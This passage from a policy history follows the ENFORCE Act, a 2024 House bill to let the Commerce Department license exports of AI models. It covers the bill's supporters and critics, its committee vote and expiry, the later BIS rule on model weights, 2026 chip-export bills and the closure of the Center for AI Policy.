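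The American Action Forum emphasized compliance costs. License reviews can be slow and often involve the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Sharing a controlled model with a foreign student in the United States can also require a license, so the think tank argued that universities would face extra costs and AI research might shift toward companies. It wrote as if the bill itself would require government approvals, but universities would have needed new licenses only if BIS imposed the requirement and their researchers worked with covered systems.

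Supporters answered that strict controls had not stopped other American industries from leading. In the September letter, the coalition cited satellites and advanced AI chips, and contrasted them with solar panels and electric vehicles, whose makers had sold technology to China with few restrictions and lost designs and intellectual property to Chinese firms. The comparison suggests that an industry can keep its lead under export controls, but it is weak evidence that the controls preserve the lead, because the signatories also attributed part of China's success in the less restricted industries to subsidies.

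Unlike satellites and chips, AI models are also "essentially costless to move across borders," as the foundation put it. This strengthens the case for control, since a foreign buyer can obtain in one purchase what cost an American company billions of dollars to develop. For this reason, the City Journal article argued that controls on models would probably help the United States more than controls on chips. But Mittelsteadt warned that a license rule is also harder to enforce for something so easy to copy.

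Restricting models could also reduce American influence abroad. The City Journal author acknowledged that Chinese firms' dependence on Llama helped American companies set global standards, and saw this as a reason for BIS to use its power sparingly. The November 2024 article in Just Security argued that limits on American open models would give China much of the world market. It noted that the Llama model in the military story dated from early 2023, and that some Chinese models already matched or surpassed American ones.

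### Who supported the bill, and why

Six people signed the September letter to congressional leaders:

- Evan Swarztrauber and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation;
- Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates safeguards for AI;
- Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy;
- Ziven Havens of the Bull Moose Project, a conservative populist group;
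- Geoffrey Cain of the National Security Institute at George Mason University.

Nobody from CAIP signed the letter, which also supported the Remote Access Security Act. That bill, which the House had passed the week before, would have let BIS control foreign access to advanced chips through the cloud.

The signatories mainly presented the ENFORCE Act as a way to compete with China. They wrote about "securing American dominance" in AI and keeping technology from the Chinese military, although they also expected future models to help people design bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks. The bill's sponsors had similar priorities. At the markup, McCaul cited a finding by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was using commercial AI to prepare its military for a war over Taiwan. In its August article, the Foundation for American Innovation compared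 the proposed controls to those that kept sensitive technology from the Soviet Union.

Groups that worked on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and CAIP, could have had a different reason to want the bill, since a careless buyer in a friendly country could also cause a catastrophe. Someone concerned mainly about China could accept unrestricted sales to friendly countries.

These motives conflict most over open-weight models. The September signatories said they would not support any effort to undermine open-source AI, which they saw as an area of American leadership. People worried about terrorists or criminals are particularly concerned about public weights because anyone can download them. The bill could attract both groups partly because it did not say how BIS should treat published models.

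### The poll behind McCaul's 64%

At the markup, McCaul also claimed public support for the bill, citing a "recent industry poll" in which 64% of respondents, including Democrats and Republicans, supported its key provisions. He did not say when the poll took place, and its sponsor and wording remain unknown. "Industry poll" could mean that a company paid for the poll or that the respondents worked in the industry. The figure is therefore poor evidence of public support.

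The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a more cautious approach to AI, has published comparable polls. TIME reported on one from late June 2024, too late to be McCaul's source. Asked to choose between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach that would keep dangerous AI tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach.

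The AI Policy Institute later asked respondents whether exporting powerful AI models to potential US adversaries should be illegal (*AIPI Transformer poll toplines*, 2025). 63% said yes, 15% said no and 23% did not know. Support was 66% among Republicans and 62% among Democrats. But the question described a ban on exports to adversaries, whereas the ENFORCE Act offered an optional power to require licenses for exports to any country, which could affect published models. Someone could favor the ban and still share the civil liberties groups' objections to the bill.

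## The committee vote, the bill's expiry and what followed

The ENFORCE Act went from introduction to committee approval in two weeks, and McCaul had planned to move even faster. On May 14, 2024, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Announces HFAC Markup on Various Measures* (2024) listed the act first among fifteen measures for a markup two days later. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on sending them to the full chamber. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) shows that the committee considered the other fourteen measures on May 16 but not the ENFORCE Act.

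The reason for the delay is unclear. SIIA dated its letter against the bill May 16, and the four civil liberties groups sent theirs on May 21. Between those dates, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Full Committee Markup Notice* (2024) added the bill to a much shorter agenda for May 22, alongside a bill on arms sales to Israel and a resolution supporting the people of Afghanistan.

### The 43–3 vote

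At the markup, McCaul praised BIS for revoking licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell semiconductors to the Chinese company Huawei, a step he called "long overdue," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). He then argued that the bureau needed clearer authority over AI. He also said the bill was aimed at "military-grade AI systems." The introduced text had no such limit, and its definition could have covered a civilian chatbot that gave enough help to someone making a weapon.

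The committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 3. Neither the committee's announcement nor LegiScan names the three opponents or gives their reasons. They may have shared the civil liberties groups' concern about publication or SIIA's about trade, or had other objections.

The margin is also weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because this committee often approves export control bills almost unanimously. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists votes on 22 measures on April 22, 2026, most of them about export controls. Sixteen passed with three or fewer votes against. The ENFORCE Act was easy to support because it imposed no license requirement by itself.

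MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the vote sent the bill to the full House. But a House committee that votes to report a bill normally still has to file a written report before the bill goes on the calendar for floor action. LegiScan's history of the bill ends with the committee's vote and shows no such filing. The civil liberties groups had suggested a committee report as one place for language protecting open AI systems, and that opportunity went unused.

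### The attempt to attach the bill to the defense law

In June McCaul filed the ENFORCE Act as an amendment to H.R. 8070, the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), with several changes from the text he had introduced in May. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defense policy, and members often try to attach bills that might not get a vote on their own. The House Armed Services Committee had approved H.R. 8070 on the same day the ENFORCE Act cleared committee, according to the Congressional Record.

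| Subject | Bill as introduced, May 2024 | Defense bill amendment, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Departments of State, Defense and Energy | Industry and academia added |
| Technologies covered | Covered AI systems, and emerging and foundational technologies identified under ECRA | Limited to technologies posing a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Five-year sunsets |
| ECRA's emerging-technology provision | No change to its exceptions | One exception rewritten |
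| Chinese military's use of US technology | No report | Report required |

Some of these changes may date from the May markup. LegiScan has only the introduced text, so the June amendment is the best guide to the revisions McCaul would accept.

The "serious risk" limit probably mattered least for AI, because the bill as introduced already used that phrase in its definition of a covered system. It mattered more for emerging and foundational technologies, which the bill as introduced covered whether or not they were especially dangerous.

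The consultation requirement partly addressed SIIA's complaint that experts had not agreed on how to measure the risks in the bill. If Commerce had to write a definition based on what a model can do, it would need help from people who test models, many of whom work at AI companies and universities. The requirement would not have given them a veto.

The sunsets would have changed the bill more. Under the original text, Congress would have had to pass a new law to take the power back, and a president who wanted to keep it could have vetoed that law. With a sunset, the power ends unless Congress renews it. That suits a technology whose dangers were still uncertain in 2024, and it gives critics a date by which the government must show that it used the power well. But if the most dangerous models arrived after five years, the power could lapse when BIS needed it most.

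The report on the Chinese military could have supplied evidence for that later decision. It would presumably have covered cases like the use of Llama by researchers linked to that military. But neither a consultation nor a sunset would have protected the publication of open models, the civil liberties groups' main concern.

McCaul's amendment was one of many submitted to the defense bill, which were numbered as high as 1,382. The House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may debate and for how long, set a "structured" rule for the bill, so members could offer only the amendments that the committee listed. McCaul's is not among the first 125 on that list, which include one to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of large language models and another to bar defense contracts with companies that supply semiconductors to Huawei. The defense law that Congress enacted in December 2024 did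 not contain the ENFORCE Act.

### Why the bill expired

The House never voted on H.R. 8315, even after the coalition letter of September 2024. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, because bills that have not become law lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. A member who wants to revive one must reintroduce it as a new bill.

No sponsor appears to have explained publicly why the bill stalled. A crowded calendar does not fully explain it, because House leaders found time for at least one other export control bill about AI. The Remote Access Security Act, on foreign access to American chips through the cloud, was on the same list for the May 16 markup. The committee approved it that day without amendment, and the House passed it in September. That bill dealt with renting hardware and raised fewer difficulties than the ENFORCE Act, which posed a First Amendment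 question and divided people who otherwise agreed about China. This difference may have mattered, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

Within two weeks of the bill's expiry, BIS did part of what the sponsors wanted, without a new law. Its "AI diffusion" rule, mainly about advanced chips, also put the weights of some closed models on the Commerce Control List. The controls on weights applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, and it also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since restricting those models would have done little to keep such capabilities from foreign buyers.

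The rule was based on the computation used to train a model, while the bill's interim definition was based on what the model could do. A developer can estimate training computation before it finishes a model, so it can tell fairly early whether it will need a license. A model's capabilities are harder to establish but more closely related to the actual danger. A small model specialized in designing proteins might have been covered only by the bill, and a very large model with no unusual ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks only by the rule.

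The rule weakens the claim that BIS needed new authority to control closed weights, and it supports Fenwick's description of the gap as "perceived." But an agency's belief that it has authority does not prove that it does, and no court ruled on the rule's treatment of model weights. McCaul's claim that BIS lacked *clear* authority is therefore easier to defend than Krishnamoorthi's claim that the authority did not exist.

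BIS may have exempted published weights because it thought that open models did more good than harm, or because it wanted to avoid a lawsuit over IEEPA's protection for informational materials. Either way, the rule did not test the government's power to control published weights, which is the power the ENFORCE Act would have changed most. The rule controlled transfers of weights, whereas the bill would also have let the government regulate Americans who worked for foreign AI laboratories, even if they transferred no weights.

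In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced it was withdrawing the rule. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries. It did not say that BIS had lacked the power to control model weights. The ENFORCE Act would not necessarily have prevented this reversal. Its license power was optional, so a new administration could have dropped a rule issued under the Act just as easily, although Commerce would still have had to maintain a definition of dangerous AI.

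The Commerce Department used existing law again in June 2026 to temporarily order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two closed models. By then two administrations had claimed authority over closed models without the ENFORCE Act.

### Congress turns to chips

After 2024, several of the bill's sponsors focused on hardware controls. Moolenaar (2025) proposed the GAIN AI Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which he filed in September 2025 as an amendment to that year's defense bill, the same route McCaul had tried. The act concerned exports of advanced AI chips and declared that American companies, startups and universities should be in the best position to innovate.

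Rep. Brian Mast of Florida, another ENFORCE Act cosponsor, had by then succeeded McCaul as chairman. His AI OVERWATCH Act passed the committee on January 21, 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports a vote of 42 to 2 and says the Trump White House opposed the policy. Trump had said he would allow Nvidia to sell AI chips to China. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) explains that the bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and had been amended to include a two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted no, and Darrell Issa voted present.

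By 2026 the committee had changed its approach to the executive branch. The ENFORCE Act, which Biden administration officials contributed to in 2024, would have given Commerce more discretion and relied on it to use that discretion well. Now the committee was trying to stop an administration from permitting sales that members thought dangerous. An optional licensing power is of little use for that, because an administration that favors exports can decline to use it.

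In late June 2026, Mast proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would require a license for certain chips going to "countries of concern." The print appears to be the House text of the next defense bill. The amendment defines allied countries separately, a distinction the ENFORCE Act did not make.

The Remote Access Security Act also returned when Rep. Michael Lawler of New York, a cosponsor of the ENFORCE Act, filed it as an amendment to the same print. The filing suggests that the bill had not yet become law. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would let the government control a foreign person's access to an American "item" over a network. It mainly targets chip rentals in data centers, but the definition refers to items in general. If BIS again put model weights on the control list, the bill might therefore let it regulate foreign customers who use a model over the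 internet without receiving a copy. The ENFORCE Act left unclear whether BIS could regulate such customers.

### Bills about models in 2026

At its April 2026 markup the committee did consider AI models, though none of the 22 titles describes a licensing power like the ENFORCE Act's. The measures closest to its subject were these:

| Bill and sponsor | Purpose | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, Huizenga | Stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models | 43–0 |
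| H.R. 6996, Fine | Make it easier to export American AI systems, hardware and standards | 37–7 |
| H.R. 8284, McCaul | Improve the administration of export licenses | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8289, Meeks | Speed up the processing of license applications | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6624, Davidson | Restrict exports of sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern | 30–14 |

Huizenga's 2026 bill addresses a way around any export license. A foreign company can train its own model on an American model's answers and so copy some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. The ENFORCE Act worked mainly by regulating Americans, so it was poorly suited to a foreign customer who conceals its purpose. Huizenga's bill is also narrower because its title covers only closed-source models, which avoids the argument over publication that complicated the ENFORCE Act.

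Fine's bill, which the committee approved on the same day as Huizenga's, aims by contrast to spread American AI abroad. SIIA and others made a similar argument in 2024, when they warned that restrictions would hand foreign markets to competitors. The two bills are compatible if the United States wants foreign customers to use American models but not to copy them.

McCaul had moved on to how BIS handles licenses. In June 2026 he filed a version of that work as an amendment to the same Rules Committee print. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* begins with licenses that BIS considers under "is informed" letters, its notices to individual companies.

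Other April bills would give BIS more export control officers abroad, authority to hire experts and better computer systems. The ENFORCE Act included none of these measures and provided no money or staff, although it would have given BIS the job of judging whether an AI model could help design a pathogen or evade human control.

None of these measures revives the bill's most contested feature, a power that could apply to the publication of open-weight models. Debate over such models continued in 2026. The lawyer Joe Khawam argued that export controls lose most of their effect once weights are public, which gave Congress a practical reason for caution as well as a constitutional one.

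### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP did not take part in the 2026 debate as a full advocacy group because it had run out of money the year before. In spring 2025, its executive director, Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that it would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days. He wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep it going and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress.

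The appeal failed, and CAIP's newsletter announced that the group was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future" after two years of advocacy. Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the staff spent their last normal week finishing projects, including Claudia Wilson's estimate of what CAIP's model legislation would cost government and industry. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also attributed the shutdown to lack of funding. CAIP laid off most of its staff and kept a small service reviewing draft legislation.

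A shortage of money was the immediate cause, but people close to the group's work disagreed about who was responsible for it. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a postmortem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety donors and researchers write, called the reasons "mixed." It blamed hiring missteps inside CAIP and also funders, who in its view set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and preferred to pay for research.

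The closing newsletter named eight bills that CAIP had publicly endorsed and that Congress had not passed. The ENFORCE Act is missing from this list too, although Kraus presented the list as a selection. The list does include one export control bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for advanced AI chips before companies can export them.
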